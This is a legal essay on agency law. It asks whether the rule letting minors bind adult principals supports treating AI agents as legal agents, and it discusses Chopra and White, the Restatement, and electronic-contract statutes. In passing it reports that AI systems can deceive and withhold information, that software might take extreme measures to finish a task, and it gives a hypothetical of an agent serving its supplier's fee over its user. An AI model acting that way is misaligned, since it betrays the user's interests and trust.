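# Minors as Agents in Agency Law and the Argument That AI Agents Can Bind Their Principals

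## Why a minor can bind an adult principal

Agency law deals with people, called agents, who act for others, called principals. When a shop assistant sells the owner's stock or a director signs for a company, the rights and duties from the deal fall on the owner or the company rather than the assistant or director. The person who deals with the agent, such as a seller or a customer, is the third party.

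In common-law countries, a minor (a person below the age of majority) can escape from most contracts that she makes for herself. But if an adult authorises her to make a contract for him, it binds him as if he had made it himself. The rule is old, and few lawyers dispute it. It has drawn new attention because some writers, including Samir Chopra and Laurence White, argue that if someone without full contractual capacity (the legal ability to bind oneself by contract) can bind a principal, perhaps a computer program can too. The strength of this comparison depends on the reasons for the rule and the conditions a minor must meet for it to apply.

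American lawyers usually take the rule from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law that courts often follow, though it is not itself law. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The relationship arises when one person shows another that he wants her to act on his behalf and under his control, and she agrees. They need not make a contract, so a child who could not bind herself by a contract of employment can still agree to run an errand.

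### Actual and apparent authority

An agent can bind the principal only if she has some kind of authority. She has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes, because of what the principal has conveyed to her, that he wants the act done.

A person has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that she has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal conveyed. Her own assurance is not enough. Dalley points out in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the American Law Institute interprets "conveyed" broadly. An owner who appoints someone to a post that customarily carries certain powers conveys that the person has them, and silence can also count where a reasonable principal would have spoken up. A principal can therefore give an agent narrow instructions in private and still be bound by the wider authority he has led outsiders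 to believe she has.

### Capacity on each side

The American Law Institute sets very different capacity tests for principals and agents, in neighbouring sections. Under §3.04, an individual can act as principal only if he would have the capacity to do the same thing in person at the time the agent acts. If a 15-year-old sends an adult to sign a contract for her, the contract is as open to challenge as if she had signed it herself.

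English judges took a while to reach the same position. In 1953 Lord Denning declared that a minor's appointment of an agent was always void, as was everything the agent did under it. O'Hare's *Agency, Infancy and Incapacity* recounts that in 1970 Denning conceded this was too wide and accepted that a minor may appoint an agent for any act by which the minor could lawfully bind himself.

Under the first sentence of §3.05, the rule for agents, any person can ordinarily be given the power to change someone else's legal position by their actions. The sentence sets no condition about age or contractual capacity. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. In English law, for example, where a statute requires a signed record of a sale, one party to the sale cannot sign as the other's agent (Bowstead, *A Digest of the Law of Agency*, 1919).

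Under the second sentence, the actor's capacity determines how far the actor takes on duties and liabilities to the person whose legal position has changed or to third parties. A minor's lack of capacity therefore limits what anyone can claim from the minor, but not what the third party can claim from the principal.

Neither sentence mentions minors, but comment b in the section's official commentary does. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) describes the comment's illustration, in which a child goes online with a parent's permission and makes purchases that bind the parent. Under the same comment, the computer is not an agent because it is not a person. The English textbooks include minors in the rule itself. Bowstead wrote that all persons of sound mind can act as agents, "including infants", an older legal term for anyone under age.

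### Why the agent's age does not matter

The textbooks explain that a minor can bind an adult principal because the contract is the principal's. Bowstead treats an authorised act as the act of the principal, with the agent "looked upon merely as an instrument". O'Hare thinks it would be irrational to deny effect to a contract because of the age of someone who is not a party to it. An older American textbook passage, *General Rule As To Power To Be Principal*, gives the example of an employer who sends the office boy to order supplies on the employer's credit. The boy is an intermediary through whom the employer and supplier reach agreement. His part ends once they have agreed, and their contract is as good as one made face to face.

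Letting a minor bind an adult principal fits the purpose of the rules on minors' contracts. Brunold (2022), in *Transactions of Minors in English and German Law*, describes that purpose as protection from improvident transactions, and finds that English law pursues it by fairly narrow means. Minors may buy, sell and part with their property, but others generally cannot enforce a minor's promises. The office boy has made no promise to pay for the supplies. If the price is absurd, the loss falls on the employer, an adult who could have sent someone else. Releasing the employer because the boy is 15 would leave the supplier to bear the cost without protecting any minor.

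Married women also lacked contractual capacity at common law, as Seng and Tan note, but they could still act as agents, and in practice they constantly did. Bowstead devotes a chapter to the subject. Under the rules it sets out, a wife who managed the household was her husband's general agent for household purchases. In an 1857 case, a labourer's wife ordered provisions on credit although her husband had given her enough money to keep house. The court held him liable for the price because the seller did not know about the money.

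Children never had implied authority to pledge a parent's credit, a point Bowstead lists as a separate rule. Most minors have the capacity to act as agents but no authority to do so. A parent must do something to confer that authority, or at least give the third party grounds to believe the child has it.

Treating the agent as an instrument works best for contracts that the principal wanted. It does not explain apparent authority well, because there the principal must honour a deal even though the agent exceeded her instructions. Dalley notes that an old legal fiction, that the agent has no identity separate from the principal's, has no supporters today. Dalley proposes instead that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences and in return may keep the benefits. On this view, too, the agent's age does not excuse the principal, and a bad bargain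 is, if anything, easier to foresee when the agent is 15.

### A bicycle for up to $300

Suppose a mother wants a used bicycle and authorises her 15-year-old son to buy one for her for up to $300. He finds a seller, explains that he is buying for his mother, and agrees on $280. He has actual authority, so the contract is between his mother and the seller. She must pay, the seller must hand over the bicycle, and the boy owes nothing. The seller cannot use the boy's age to back out if a better offer arrives.

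If the boy never mentions his mother, she is an undisclosed principal, and O'Hare explains that the seller may hold either her or the boy to the contract. The seller does better to choose the mother, because the boy could raise all the defences that minors have. The contract binds her even if the same purchase by the boy for himself would have been void.

Now suppose that he agrees to pay $350. He knows the limit, so he cannot reasonably believe that his mother wants this purchase, and he has no actual authority. If she has had no contact with the seller and has done nothing else to suggest that her son was free to agree on a price, he has no apparent authority either. She then owes nothing, not even $300, because the seller never agreed to sell at that price. If she later adopts the deal, which is called ratification, it binds her.

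If the mother does not ratify the contract, the seller may still have a claim against the boy. Anyone who makes a contract as an agent impliedly promises the third party that he has authority to make it. An adult who broke this promise, called the warranty of authority, would have to compensate the seller for the lost bargain. O'Hare argues that a minor has a defence to such a claim unless the facts amount to the tort of deceit. The seller could therefore sue the boy if he knew the limit and lied that his mother had approved $350, but would probably get nothing from him if he had misremembered it. O'Hare was writing about Australian law and did not present this as a settled rule, but it agrees with the second sentence of §3.05, which makes an agent's liability to third parties depend on the agent's own capacity.

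Finally, suppose the mother telephoned the seller that morning, said her son was coming to buy the bicycle for her, and promised to pay whatever price the two agreed on. She then told the boy not to pay more than $300. If he agrees to $350, the contract binds her, because the seller reasonably believes the boy has authority and that belief comes from her own words. The seller can hold her to the sale and has no reason to pursue the boy.

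Under §8.09 an agent has a duty to stay within his actual authority, and the minor has cost his mother $50 more than she meant to spend. Whether she can recover the $50 depends on his capacity. Even if she had hired him under a contract, O'Hare thinks she could not normally enforce it against him and would have to rely on the duties of loyalty that come with being an agent. He might still be able to sue her for his commission.

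The boy's age can also affect whether it was reasonable for the seller to believe that he had authority. If his mother had said on the telephone only that he was coming to look at the bicycle for her, a court would have to ask whether a sensible seller would assume that a 15-year-old could settle the price alone, and his age would count against the seller.

### The least that a minor must understand

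Not every child can be an agent. Seng and Tan state the common-law requirement as "sufficient understanding to consent to the agency and to do the act required". They connect it with comment b, under which a person's physical and mental abilities limit their power to affect the legal relations of others. O'Hare similarly requires enough mental capacity to form the intentions needed to make a contract, and Bowstead requires a sound mind.

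Whether a minor is able to act as an agent is a question of fact about the particular child and task, separate from whether the child has contractual capacity. A 15-year-old can easily qualify as an agent to buy a bicycle. A three-year-old who doesn't know what a price is cannot, whatever instructions a parent gives.

Seng and Tan cite three English cases for the requirement of understanding, Smally v Smally (1700), Watkins v Vince (1818) and Re D'Angibau (1880), along with a Canadian decision of 2012. Smally is doubtful support, because Bowstead cites it for a different proposition, that an agent's personal liability depends on the agent's own capacity to contract. That idea, which is in the second sentence of §3.05, has no bearing on how much an agent must understand. The definition of agency is a firmer basis for the requirement, because an agent must agree to act for the principal, and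 a child cannot agree to something she does not understand at all.

The threshold is not high. In an English railway case of 1878, also in Bowstead, a principal authorised a man who could not read to sign a contract, then tried and failed to escape it on the ground that the man had been unable to read its terms. An agent evidently need not follow every detail of what he signs, but he does need to understand that he is making an agreement for someone else. The textbooks' word "instrument" therefore fits him badly, because a pen or a telephone needs no understanding to work.

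The German Civil Code uses a fixed age instead of the common law's case-by-case test. Under section 164, a representative's declaration takes effect directly for and against the principal if it is made in the principal's name and within the representative's powers. Section 165 applies this rule even when the representative has only limited capacity to contract, as minors do from the age of seven. The 15-year-old could therefore buy the bicycle for his mother in Germany as well. If such a minor acts without authority, section 179 exempts him from liability to the third party, unless he acted with the approval of his own legal representative, normally a parent.

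The agreement between the two systems is significant because they differ so much on minors' own contracts. Brunold finds that German law almost completely denies minors the power to transact by themselves and gives control to their parents. Yet even German law lets a minor make a contract that binds somebody else, because the minor needs no protection from it.

Section 165 does not cover representatives with no capacity at all. This group includes children under seven and people whose lasting mental disturbance prevents them from exercising their will freely. Section 105 makes their declarations void, so an order placed by a six-year-old representative does not bind the principal, however well the child understood the errand. A common law court, by contrast, would have to ask what that particular child understood.

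## How Chopra and White apply the rule to software

Chopra and White came to the rule about minors through a puzzle in contract law, which they call the contracting problem. A contract needs two parties who agree on its terms. If software settles the terms of a deal and its user never sees them, it is hard to say how the user agreed.

Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, illustrate it with a merchant who sells widgets through a computer. A buyer who has never dealt with the merchant asks the computer for a price. The computer calculates one with a formula it developed itself, accepts the order, has the goods sent and debits the buyer's bank account. The merchant never knows the sale took place.

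A contract requires someone to have intended to accept the order, and Allen and Widdison see three possibilities. The intention may have been the computer's alone, but a computer cannot be a party to a contract, so the two actual parties would not have agreed on anything. It may have been the merchant's, but the merchant knew nothing of the order. Or the program may have contained the merchant's intention, which is hard to believe if the computer reached the decision by itself. Yet if courts refused to enforce such sales, traders would have to approve each one in person, which Allen and Widdison think would remove all the advantages of the technology.

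### Five possible solutions

When they took up the problem, Samir Chopra was in the computer science department at Brooklyn College and Laurence White worked for Britain's financial regulator. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents* (2004), a paper for a conference on artificial intelligence, compare five ways to explain how such a contract could bind the user:

1. The software is a mere tool or means of communication, so whatever it does counts as the user's own act. This is the tool rule.
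2. The user makes a unilateral offer, which is a standing offer to the whole world. Here it is an offer to honour contracts made through the software, and anyone can accept it by dealing with the software.
3. The user's outward conduct matters, not the user's private thoughts. Under this objective theory of intention, which prevails in the United States, a contract binds the user if the other party had reason to believe that the user meant to agree.
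4. The software is the user's legal agent but not a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties.
5. The software is a legal person and acts as the user's agent in the same way as a human being.

The tool rule was already the usual approach in proposed laws on electronic contracts, and Chopra and White expected it to last for some time. They object that it binds the user to everything the software does, including its mistakes, which is stricter than the rule for human agents. The mother who set a $300 limit for the bicycle could normally refuse her son's $350 deal, but under the tool rule she would be bound if software had made the same deal for her.

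Chopra and White also think the rule becomes less realistic as software gains discretion. In *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, Chopra (2010) explains that a program may reach a decision through negotiation that its user would have rejected on review. The program is then producing the terms of the offer, and Chopra thinks it misleading to describe it as passing on terms that the user has already chosen.

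The unilateral offer works well for a vending machine, whose owner has fixed the price in advance. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr had objected that it fails once software sets the terms, because the seller cannot have intended each of them. He similarly doubted the objective theory, arguing that people who use such software cannot be taken to assent to contracts they do not know about and cannot predict.

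Chopra and White answer that autonomous behaviour need not be erratic. A good employee makes decisions without consulting her employer, but stays within known limits and acts predictably. Software can do the same, so a seller may reasonably believe that the user assents to a price the user has never seen. The seller could not reasonably believe this if the software offered him $28,000 for a used bicycle. In that case, they say, neither the unilateral offer nor the objective theory would bind the user.

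By this reasoning, discretion alone does not defeat either theory. Chopra and White have another reason for looking further. Courts use the law of agency, with its rules on authority, rather than these theories to decide when a human agent's act counts as the principal's. This criticism is milder than their criticism of the tool rule, because it suggests that agency law would be the more natural choice but not that the alternatives would produce bad results.

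### The argument from minors

Software cannot make a contract for itself, which seems to be a good reason to deny that it can make one for anybody else. The rule about minors supplies the answer. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Minors lack full contractual capacity, but they can make contracts that bind the adults who authorised them.
2. The power to bind a principal therefore does not depend on the capacity to bind oneself.
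3. Software has no contractual capacity.
4. Its lack of contractual capacity therefore does not, by itself, prevent it from binding its user.

The steps follow from one another, and the first is settled law. But they show only that a lack of contractual capacity does not prevent software from acting as an agent. The same reasoning applies to a bicycle, which cannot be an agent for other reasons. Software must still meet the law's other conditions for agents. Chopra and White acknowledged one of them in 2004, when they wrote that an agent must be of sound mind and that courts would have to adapt this requirement for software.

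Chopra and White mention children only in passing in their 2004 paper, while discussing the mental capacity of agents. They rely instead on Roman slaves, who could make contracts for their masters, to show that an agent need not be a legal person. The paper appeared two years before the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, so they present the rule about children as general Anglo-American law and not as an application of §3.05.

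The argument is usually traced to two later works: "Artificial Agents and the Contracting Problem", a 2009 article in an Illinois law journal, and Chopra and White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Seng and Tan cite pages 401–402 of the article and 41–42 of the book for the claim that software can be a legal agent because a child can. The sentence they quote from the book is about personhood, not age. In it, Chopra and White write that an artificial agent could have authority to make contracts for its operator "without itself having legal personality". The article is a version of the book's second chapter (Chopra 2012), so the two works are not independent statements of the argument.

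### Buying the bicycle with software

Suppose the mother gives the errand to an AI agent instead of her son. She tells it to buy a used bicycle for up to $300 and gives it access to her email account and a payment card. It searches the listings, writes to a seller and negotiates a price of $280. She learns the price when the receipt arrives.

Chopra and White define an artificial agent's authority as the set of contracts that it has the means to conclude and has been instructed or permitted to conclude. The purchase at $280 is one of them. The contract is therefore between the mother and the seller, as it would have been if her son had made it, and the software has no obligations under it. She agreed to the purchase when she gave the software its authority, so it does not matter that she never saw the terms. For the same reason, agency law allows a company to be a party to thousands of sales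 that its directors have never heard of.

The software needs both permission and the means to act. If the card has a limit of $1,000, the software is able to pay $350 but does not have the mother's permission to do so. If she asks for a bicycle but gives the software no way to accept an offer, it can only give her a list of offers.

Actual authority normally depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Under Chopra and White's definition, a court wouldn't have to decide whether software believes anything, because it could compare the purchase with the instructions and access the mother gave. That comparison is easy if she set a limit of $300, but harder if she asked for "a decent bicycle at a sensible price". If the boy were buying, a court would ask what he could reasonably have understood her to mean. The definition includes no replacement for that question when the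 buyer is a program.

The software may also make a choice that the mother dislikes, such as buying a red bicycle for $280 when she would have picked a blue one for $260, but she must still pay. In a passage that Seng and Tan quote from the 2009 article, Chopra and White say that authority includes the discretion to take "decisions the principal herself would not have taken". They see this as a reason to treat software as an agent, since it too makes choices for someone who might have chosen differently.

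If the software agrees to $350, the mother can refuse the purchase unless she led the seller to believe that the software was free to settle the price. The same would be true if her son had agreed to it. If she refuses, the seller is slightly worse off than he would be with the boy, because he might have had a claim against a boy who lied about the limit but cannot sue software that is not a legal person.

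### Whether the software needs a contract with its user

Some legal systems require a contract between the principal and the agent, which software cannot enter into because it is not a person. Chopra and White reply that Anglo-American law has no such requirement. In their view, the principal need only be willing for the agent to bind him in dealings with third parties. A country that requires a contract would have to consider making software a legal person or else adopt the Anglo-American rule.

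This answers the objection about a contract, but §1.01 of the *Restatement (Third)* still requires the agent's consent. A boy who takes his mother's instructions and sets off for the seller's house has consented. It is much less clear that a program consents when its user starts it.

English law gives Chopra and White some support here. The 1996 edition of Bowstead's textbook accepts that the agent may not need to have agreed to the authority, or even to have known of it, where only the relations between principal and third party are in issue. Although the editor adds that such a case would be unusual, it would be the normal case with software.

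### Legal agency without personhood

In 2004 Chopra and White concluded that making software a legal person was neither necessary nor desirable for solving the contracting problem. The advantage would be that a third party could sue software that exceeded its authority, just as it could sue an adult agent for breach of the warranty of authority. They thought this a small gain because people seldom rely on that warranty.

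They also saw practical difficulties. A program may run as many copies that communicate with one another, and it is unsettled whether these are one entity or several. Other writers had proposed a public register of artificial agents, like the one for companies, but its costs might outweigh its benefits. Civil-law countries associate legal personhood with having assets that can satisfy a judgment. It is unclear where software would get such assets, though Chopra and White suggested that it might earn them by working.

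In their later work, Chopra and White kept legal agency without personhood separate from personhood. Scholz (2018), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, quotes a passage from their 2009 article in which their list of solutions has grown to six. They describe legal agency without personhood as more radical than the first four, and personhood as the most radical. In the article's abstract, which Blackman (2012) reprinted in a blog post about the book, they ask only for "a limited form of legal agency".

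The book deals with contracts in its second chapter and personhood in its fifth, but readers still confused the two proposals. In *Artificial Agents and the Law*, a post about the symposium, Chopra (2012) complained that most participants had gone straight to the "speculative" part on personhood, which made the book's actual proposals seem more drastic than they were. The publisher's description may have added to the confusion, since it mentions an argument for the legal personhood of an artificial agent but not the narrower proposal about legal agency.

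The approach still has supporters. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay conclude that attributing software's acts to people through agency law achieves the practical aims of the personhood proposals without giving AI systems personhood or moral standing.

### What users and third parties would gain

In a 2010 article, Chopra says the purpose of making software a legal agent is to protect the people who use it and deal with it. It would protect users mainly by limiting what the software can commit them to. The mother would have to honour the purchases she authorised, or appeared to authorise, but not every purchase her software made.

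Third parties could rely on a large body of existing law. Apparent authority would protect a seller whom the mother had misled about her software's limits. The law could also treat the user as knowing what the software learned in a transaction, as it does when the agent is human. If the seller told the software that the bicycle's frame had a crack, the mother could not later claim that nobody had warned her.

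In an earlier post, also called *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra (2012) thinks that attributing an agent's knowledge to its principal is an even stronger reason than contracts to treat software as a legal agent. An email company might claim it respects its customers' privacy because only software reads their messages. If the software is the company's legal agent, the company cannot so easily deny knowing what the software has read.

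The interests of users and third parties conflict when software exceeds its authority. If the mother may refuse the $350 purchase, the seller loses a sale he would have kept under the tool rule. Chopra and White recognised in 2004 that the choice between the solutions depends partly on who should bear such risks, and left that question to economists of law. By 2012 Chopra was arguing that legal agency allocates those risks better.

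Chopra (2012), in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*, writes that Deborah DeMott, an agency law specialist at Duke University, called the attempt to apply agency doctrine to software "lively and ingenious" but disagreed about how exactly the doctrine fits.

Scholz applies agency law differently, treating algorithms as "constructive agents" that are not persons. Chopra and White rely mainly on authority the user gives in advance, while Scholz expects companies to rely more on ratification because they often cannot foresee what a complex algorithm will agree to. A company would have to provide objective evidence that it knew what the algorithm had done and intended to be bound. It could do this by running a second algorithm that reports on the first, insuring against the first one's unpredictability, or having a person approve each transaction. Human approval is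 the simplest, but it would bring back the work that Allen and Widdison's merchant used a computer to avoid.

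## Whether a legal agent must be a person with understanding and duties

The rule about minors answers one objection to treating software as a legal agent, that it lacks contractual capacity. But a 15-year-old who buys a bicycle for his mother is also a legal person, understands the errand, agreed to run it, and owes his mother duties while he does. Software may lack these attributes, so how far the comparison holds depends on which of them the law requires of an agent.

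### The child and the computer

Section 1.04(5) of the *Restatement (Third)* defines a person as a human individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations. Under comment e, only a person can be a principal or an agent, which excludes animals, inanimate objects and computer programs. The comment classes a computer program as an instrumentality, or tool, of its user.

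This is why, in the American Law Institute's illustration of online shopping, the child can be the parent's agent but the computer cannot. A computer that only transmits a child's order is an easy case because it chooses nothing. But the Institute's reason does not depend on choice, so it would equally exclude software that picked the goods and bargained over the price.

The minor is a poor precedent on personhood. A boy who acts as his mother's agent lacks part of his contractual capacity, but he has been a legal person since birth. Chopra and White list children among the legal persons who may need someone else to exercise their rights. The rule that lets the boy bind his mother cannot show that something with no rights or duties could do the same, because no minor is in that position.

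Chopra and White's example of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons, shows that a working legal system can give someone without rights the power to bind another person, though not that the common law has done so. English law offers a closer example. Until the middle of the 19th century, as Chopra and White note, a married woman had for most purposes no legal personality separate from her husband's, yet wives still bound their husbands to household purchases. But slaves and wives understood a bargain as well as anyone. Neither they nor minors are a precedent for an agent that lacks both personhood and human understanding.

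### Attempts to get round the exclusion

Comment e reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) stresses the words "at present." The Institute was describing the software of 2006, and Lior argues that the description does not fit later software and that the provision should change accordingly.

The wording supports this argument less than it seems to. "At present" qualifies only the sentence about tools, not the preceding one, under which a program cannot act as a principal or an agent. That rule follows from the requirement that a principal or an agent be able to hold rights and owe duties. Software does not come closer to meeting this requirement by becoming more capable. A legislature or a court would have to give it that capacity.

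Matthew Scherer, whom Lior quotes, wrote in 2018 that the lack of personhood "would present no barrier" to treating AI systems as agents of the people who create or deploy them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a passage in which Scherer points out that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence, use discretion and sometimes act against instructions. That is a good reason to think agency law would suit software, but it does not resolve the problem of comment e, which excludes software for a different reason.

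Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, accepts that an agent must be a person but argues that software can be a person. Powell reads the *Restatement* as requiring a degree of autonomy that simple programs lack but that systems able to handle unforeseen situations now have. The Institute's own notes count against this reading. They quote the philosopher Charles Taylor on a cat stalking a bird. The cat has purposes and desires of its own but is not a person, whereas a company is a person even though it has no desires.

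Powell's alternative, which the law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed, is to give the software control of a company. Someone forms a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that the company will act as the software determines, and withdraws as its only member. Where state law requires every company to have a member, two such companies can be members of each other. The mother could then appoint the company to buy her bicycle. This would probably satisfy §1.04(5), but her legal agent would be the company, not the software. Powell concedes that legislatures could easily amend their company statutes to prevent this arrangement.

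Full legal personhood for AI has met strong resistance. In 2017 the European Parliament called for work on an "electronic personality" for robots as a long-term possibility. Lior recounts that more than 150 experts objected and that the European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not mention the idea.

Two German law professors have proposed giving software less than full legal personhood. Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood*, would give software that makes decisions under uncertainty a limited legal personhood suited to its role of making contracts for others. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, would use partial legal capacity, a status German law already gives to companies that are still being formed. Such a company can buy goods and hire staff, for example, but cannot do things that require registration.

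Schirmer prefers partial capacity because lawmakers would then need a reason to grant software each right, whereas with full personhood they would need a reason to deny it constitutional rights or the protections that workers have. Software with partial capacity would be in much the same position as a minor, with some legal powers and not others. The argument from minors depends on software being in that position, but the law would have to change first.

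Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under current common law, but disagreement about whether that is right. The Institute cited only one article, from 2000, to support its position and left out earlier writers who disagreed. Scherer, along with Chopra and White, is among those who challenge the exclusion, while Bayern, Anthony Bellia and Matthew Oliver broadly support it.

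Kolt suggests they could be reconciled by saying that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks the case grows weaker, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. Agency law therefore stops being useful when software escapes its user's control, which is when the hardest liability questions arise.

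### Whether software understands enough

Chopra and White accepted that courts would have to adapt the requirement of understanding for software. They were more confident in answering a related objection, that software cannot exchange promises because it has no intentions. A shopping website that emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records has done what a telephone clerk would do, and more reliably. They would have courts infer the necessary intention from that performance by taking an "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims.

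Carrying out a single routine is too easy a test of agency. A three-year-old who takes a signed order into a shop may complete the purchase, but only as a messenger. The 15-year-old qualifies as an agent because he can cope when the errand changes. If the seller offers a different bicycle or asks who will pay, he can respond knowing that he is buying for his mother. For a fair comparison, software should face the same test, which the shopping websites of 2004 would have failed.

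Seng and Tan object that the software of their day had no real autonomy. They classed it all as "Weak AI", meaning it could not solve an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. They argue that even surprising behaviour stays within limits that people set. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake and later called brilliant, but it was still pursuing the goal its designers had given it. Seng and Tan add that software has no concept of the loyalty expected of an agent unless someone explicitly programs it in.

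The claims about narrow abilities and explicit programming describe the technology of 2021 and are now out of date. By late 2026 a single AI agent can order groceries, book flights and conduct market research, planning the steps and using other programs to carry them out. It can negotiate with a seller about a bicycle it has no prior record of, and can explain what loyalty requires of an agent without anyone having written a rule about it. Kolt considers the old picture of a "programmed machine" inaccurate, partly because AI systems can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. Such behavior is undesirable in an agent, but it requires far more than mechanically executing instructions. By the standard applied to minors, current AI agents understand enough to buy a bicycle.

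Seng and Tan also deny that software has subjective experience, and newer models do not settle that question. It may not matter here, because a court that tests a child's understanding asks what the child can follow and do, and it could ask the same about a program.

Progress since 2021 does not weaken Seng and Tan's separate objection about personhood. An AI agent in 2026 has no more legal rights or duties than its predecessors had, and they conclude that only legislation could make it a legal agent. They also argue that an artificial agent may consist of several others and is hard to identify as a single entity. This argument is stronger now that AI agents can delegate work to other AI agents. If one program finds the bicycle, another negotiates and a third pays, it is unclear which of them would hold the rights and duties of the mother's agent.

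### Consent and loyalty

The boy could have refused to go or given up halfway, but software cannot resign. Lior sees little difficulty in this, because the law sometimes infers an agency from the circumstances, and software's connection with its user could be enough. On this view, the software becomes an agent when someone switches it on and remains one, perhaps for a series of users, until someone switches it off.

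That drops the requirement of the agent's consent without showing that the agent consented. This can be defended, since one reason to require consent is that agency imposes duties on the agent, and software that bears no duties needs no protection from them. But the definition of agency in §1.01 includes loyalty, and software that owes its user nothing does not meet that part of the definition.

According to Kolt, the duty of loyalty bars an agent from taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions, supporting the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Seng and Tan find it difficult to see how software code could owe such duties. Lior replies that the duties exist because human agents have interests of their own, whereas software has only the purposes people give it. Lior worries more about excessive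 loyalty, such as software that takes extreme measures to finish a task.

This reply is weaker now than it was in 2020. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing. An agent with no interests of its own can still serve someone other than its user. For-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and Kolt argues that by default these agents do not have the single-minded loyalty that the law expects, "[a]t least not to their users". They might, for instance, use what they learn about a user to produce personalised marketing or to train new models.

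Suppose the company that supplies the mother's software earns a fee from one listings site, and the software buys a bicycle there for $280 although a similar one was on sale elsewhere for $240. If her son had secretly accepted $20 from the seller to agree to the higher price, he would have broken his duty to her. The software owes her no such duty, so any claim she has must be against the company, and she may never find out about the fee.

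She would still normally have to pay the seller if he knew nothing of the arrangement. An agent's breach of duty does not by itself release the principal from a contract with an innocent third party, as when the mother vouched for her son by telephone and he overspent. Divided loyalty is therefore a weak reason to deny that software can bind its user, but a much better reason to doubt that agency law describes their relationship.

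### Who the seller can sue

A seller who loses money because the boy lied about his authority can sue him, and the boy may one day be able to pay. The seller cannot sue software, because, as Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot*, robots are property and lack the legal status to sue or be sued.

Chopra and White thought the loss of the warranty of authority unimportant in practice, and added that the seller may have a product liability claim against the software's designer. The comparison with minors supports them, since on O'Hare's view an honest but mistaken boy would not be liable for breach of the warranty either. But they were writing in 2004, about a warranty that people seldom used against human agents. If thousands of people use the same program and it misreads their spending limits, unauthorised deals could become common.

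Seng and Tan's more basic objection is that the warranty is a promise, and they do not see how software can make one. If the seller could enforce the warranty against the mother because she owned the software, she would be both principal and agent. If he could enforce it against the developer, the developer would in effect become her agent.

Compensation need not depend on a promise by the software, however. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested a register of autonomous robots backed by compulsory insurance. In Roman law, a master could let his slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, which could limit the master's liability for the slave's dealings. Ugo Pagallo has discussed a version for robots, though Lior thinks it adds nothing to what agency law already provides.

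Lior also discusses a comparison between AI and children in tort, the law of compensation for harm, rather than in contract. If the boy damages the seller's other bicycles, the seller may be able to sue the mother for failing to supervise him. The seller would have to show that she knew her son tended to cause that kind of damage and did nothing about it. She would be liable for her own carelessness, whereas the contract for the bicycle binds her without any fault because she authorised it.

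Lior rejects the comparison for accidents. A child has a parent as supervisor, but it is unclear whether software's owner, operator, designer or trainer should count as its supervisor. Lior would instead hold the person behind the software liable without proof of fault, as employers are for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A court could accept that rule for accidents and still hold that software cannot be a legal agent when it makes a contract.

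## Whether the principal is bound without any legal agent

The comparison with minors matters only if the law requires a legal agent to connect the mother with the seller. Seng and Tan argue that it does not. Under the tool rule, a mother who uses software to buy a bicycle is buying it herself.

The American Law Institute illustrates the rule with a dog whose owner has trained it to collect beer from a local store and pays the store later. If the dog fetches beer without being told to, the owner must still pay. Seng and Tan explain that a legal agent acts on behalf of a principal, whereas the owner acts through the dog. The illustration doesn't cover the harder case, in which the dog brings back something other than beer, such as champagne.

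### Legislation on electronic contracts

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which a national commission drafted for the states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two "electronic agents", or one electronic agent and a human, can form a contract without anyone reviewing what the software did. The Act covers sales between private individuals, so it would apply to the bicycle.

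The drafters used "electronic agent" to mean a machine, so the phrase supports Chopra and White less than it appears to. In their comments, the drafters call such a program a tool of the person who uses it, and they hold that person responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". Their answer to the contracting problem is that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. On that view, Allen and Widdison's merchant would have intended the sale by putting the computer to work, despite never hearing of the order.

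The drafters were thinking of software that could act only within its preset programming. They accepted, citing Allen and Widdison, that computers might one day learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. In 2021, Seng and Tan saw no reason to interpret the term that way. Today's AI agents are much closer to the learning computers the drafters imagined, but the drafters did not suggest what should replace the tool rule for such computers.

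The Act is less clear about software that breaks its instructions. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters take this to include the acts of the person's employees and tools, but in their examples the employee has authority and the computer orders goods within set parameters. A purchase at $280 fits the computer example, but one at $350 does not. For software errors, the drafters mostly rely on the general law of mistake, under which a mistaken party can sometimes escape a contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake.

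Congress left even more unresolved in the E-SIGN Act (Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act) of 2000. Under the Act, no one may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so a court could look to the tool rule or to agency law.

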